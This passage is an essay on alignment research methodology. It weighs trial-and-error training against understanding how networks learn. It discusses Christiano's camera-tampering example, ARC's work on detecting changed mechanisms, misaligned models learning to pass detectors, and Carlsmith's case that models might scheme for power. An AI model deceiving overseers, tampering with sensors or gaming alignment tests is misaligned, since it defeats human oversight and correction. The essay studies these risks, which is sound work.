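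### The argument for better data and more attempts

If data determine most of what a model learns, a designer who knows the data well needs only a rough knowledge of the learner. Hoogland wants a theory of learning, but he considers data more important than the architecture or the amount of computation. Changing the dataset produces a completely different model even when the architecture stays the same, and different architectures trained on the same data often develop very similar internal representations.

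The evidence that trial and error can replace knowledge of the learner is stronger for average performance than for particular behaviours. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the individual pretraining run had more effect than the choice of data on which harmful prompts a model refused.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the inductive bias of neural networks is mostly helpful, because deep learning wouldn't be economically useful unless it were strongly inclined to generalize the way people want. Economic usefulness is good evidence about behaviour that customers see every day, but much weaker evidence about behaviour that is rare or depends on circumstances that haven't arisen yet.

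### Methods meant to work for any learner

In *My research methodology*, Christiano tries to avoid the question of how networks generalize. He wants to prevent AI systems from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, and observes that most ways of doing so depend on detailed facts about what networks learn. He therefore looks for a training method that, in any plausible story he can think of, doesn't produce a system that behaves this way. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for a story in which it fails, and rejects the method if he finds a plausible one, even if it probably wouldn't happen.

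In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows a fake scene that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano doesn't know whether or when a network would do this, but he rejects the method because it might.

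Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves, and a method that passes this test could work on future systems very unlike today's. But such a method may not exist. Christiano put the chance of finding one at 25 to 50 percent. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

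Critics object that Christiano's stories involve unrealistic networks, such as one that simulates the world atom by atom. He replies that a method that fails on simple kinds of reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated ones, because he knows of no method that depends on the reasoning being complicated. He also expects any finished method to rely on some experimental measurements, such as how easily a model can learn certain human preferences. So even a worst-case method would require some knowledge of the learner, though perhaps only a few measurable quantities.

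The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. It plans to build an estimator that the model can't fool, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. One of its main results so far is an algorithm that uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. This could eventually help with faults too rare for random testing to find. The developer would need a reliable way to work out what the weights do, but would not need to know how training produced them.

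ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an idea for the camera problem. During training, the AI predicts convincing videos because the cameras record real events. If someone tampers with the cameras, the videos are convincing because someone designed them to be. A method that detected this change of mechanism could catch the tampering even if no one had imagined it in advance, provided the two mechanisms are different enough to tell apart.

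### What the good regulator theorem proves

A well-known theorem from control theory seems to settle the dispute in favour of understanding the learner. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators, which act on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the designer is the regulator and the learner is the system, the title suggests that a good designer must have a model of the learner.

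What Conant and Ashby prove is more modest. In their setup, the system is in state s with some fixed probability, the regulator takes an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes,

H = −Σ p(z)·log p(z), summed over all outcomes z,

is as low as possible. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy chooses its action as a function of the state, r = h(s).

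The proof first shows that in an optimal regulator, all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to B, the regulator could lower the entropy by more often choosing an action that leads to the more common outcome. The regulator can therefore keep just one action for each state without changing the outcomes.

"Model" therefore means only that the state fixes the action, and the function h may give the same action in every state. In the linear example with the training point (1, 2), a designer who adds the input (1, 0) with target 1 gets the output 1 from every learner that fits both points. If the state is the type of learner, this designer takes the same action in every state and the entropy is 0, so the designer is an optimal regulator without knowing how the learners differ.

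Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose an action, but it doesn't have to do this internally. He offers a modified theorem with a condition under which a regulator must build an internal model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their weak sense, although these are more complicated than necessary. They also measure success by how constant the outcome is, regardless of whether it is good, so a thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 40°C all year gets the best possible score, an entropy of 0.

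Conant and Ashby also draw a distinction that is more relevant to designers, between regulation that responds to errors and regulation that responds to their causes. In their example, a cow's brain responds to a drop in blood temperature by making the body produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. The cow's skin also senses cold air, which lets the body produce heat before the blood cools. Regulation that responds only to errors can't be perfect, because it needs an error to respond to. Training, testing and adjusting an AI is regulation of this kind, so it suits problems in which developers can notice the errors and recover from them.

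### When trial and error works

Trial and error can replace knowledge of the learner if failures are visible, tolerable and reversible, and if the next learner resembles the last. The automated search for rewards in robot simulations nearly met these conditions. A score revealed most failures, a bad run wasted only computing time, the simulation could start again, and every round used the same training algorithm. Similarly, a teacher who could test the learner and add examples did not need to know its learning rate.

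Visibility depends on what developers think to test for. Before 2025, for example, they didn't know to test for emergent misalignment. Cost limits the number of attempts, most severely in pretraining large models. Reversibility depends on the kind of failure. A company can withdraw a model that gives rude answers, but it can't recover private data that a model has already published.

AI models change quickly, which makes it harder to judge how much successive learners resemble each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua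 and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose 30 percent of the models that pass a developer's test have learned an unwanted rule. If a model fails, the developer can retrain with new seeds until one passes. That model still has a 30 percent chance of having learned the unwanted rule, because retraining with a new seed doesn't change how often passing models learn it.

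A further check can improve these odds. Of every 100 runs that pass the first test, 30 have the unwanted rule. A check that catches half of them and raises no false alarms leaves 15 bad runs out of 85, or about 18 percent. Another check that independently catches half of the remaining bad runs would lower this to about 10 percent, but one that catches only runs already removed would leave it at 18 percent. The developer therefore needs checks that miss different bad runs, and choosing them requires some idea of how the unwanted rule might show up.

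The developer also has to keep the test out of training. MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. Retraining until a model passes therefore raises the chance of getting an aligned one from 10 percent to 50 percent, and takes 5.6 attempts on average.

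If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10 percent, because misaligned models can learn to pass with only a small change. Similarly, someone looking for a French speaker can ask strangers to translate a phrase, but if the searcher announces the phrase in advance and offers a prize, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

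MacDermott's calculation assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. A reader objected that many ideas would work if alignment is easy, and almost none would if it is hard. The table compares MacDermott's assumption with an extreme version of this objection, in which there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does.

| Test results | Chance of an aligned model if ideas are independent | Chance if all ideas work or none does |
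|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first attempt | 50% | 50% |
| One failure, then a pass | 50% | 10% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 50% | 1.2% |

If the ideas either all work or all fail, each failure is evidence that none of them works, and a later pass is probably a false positive. A developer who forgot the earlier failures would be far too confident in the model that passed.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment. A developer has to decide which to train on and which to hold back. Holding back more makes it easier to measure alignment afterwards, but may make each attempt less likely to produce a good model.

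### Hidden goals and the counting argument

A model with a hidden goal can pass both the original test and the further checks because passing serves that goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether a model might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. If a check that normally caught half the bad runs caught none of the runs that produced such models, the 30 percent in the example would stay at 30 percent. People might not see a failure until they had given the model enough access to do serious harm, which retraining could not undo.

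Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. One of his reasons is a counting argument. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, since doing so would help it gain power later. A model that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. If training could produce any of these goals, scheming would seem a likely result.

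Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network trained on 992 problems that each add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so an enormous number of functions fit the training problems and give wrong answers elsewhere. A function drawn at random from those that fit would get only about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, but trained networks do far better.

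Large networks can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got at most 53 percent of new examples right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on new examples, although many of the bad solutions had weights close to those it found. Counting the solutions is therefore a poor way to predict which one training will reach.

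Counting also gives different answers depending on what one counts. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with a puzzle about a random line drawn across a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle. The answer depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints on the circle at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

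One reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possible goals under almost any way of choosing. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, but natural selection made legs common. Similarly, predicting an AI's goals would require knowing what training selects for.

Carlsmith accepts that his argument isn't rigorous and prefers a looser version. Models seem able to become schemers in many ways and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless there is reason to think training avoids it. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he agrees that the success of deep learning shows that training disfavours overfitting, but he doubts that it shows the same about scheming, because a schemer could pursue one goal consistently in training and in use.

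Engineers can use trial and error against overfitting because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on held-out data, so they can see the problem and try something else. A schemer would give the right answers on the same data, so decades of success against overfitting provide little evidence that trial and error works on failures that ordinary tests can't reveal.

Belrose and Pope give further reasons to expect that training won't produce schemers. They argue that a network's goals are just patterns in its behaviour, which people can largely predict from the behaviour in its training data, but they acknowledge that which of several conflicting patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations is still an open question. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices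 a subtle sign that it could escape.

Researchers could test that last argument, because it depends on what a particular learner finds easy to learn. Some models trained with inoculation prompting behave well under most prompts and badly under a few, so networks can learn to switch between good and bad behaviour. But those models had trained on examples of the bad behaviour, and a schemer would have to learn to switch without them. Good behaviour in a test is also becoming harder to interpret, because recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.
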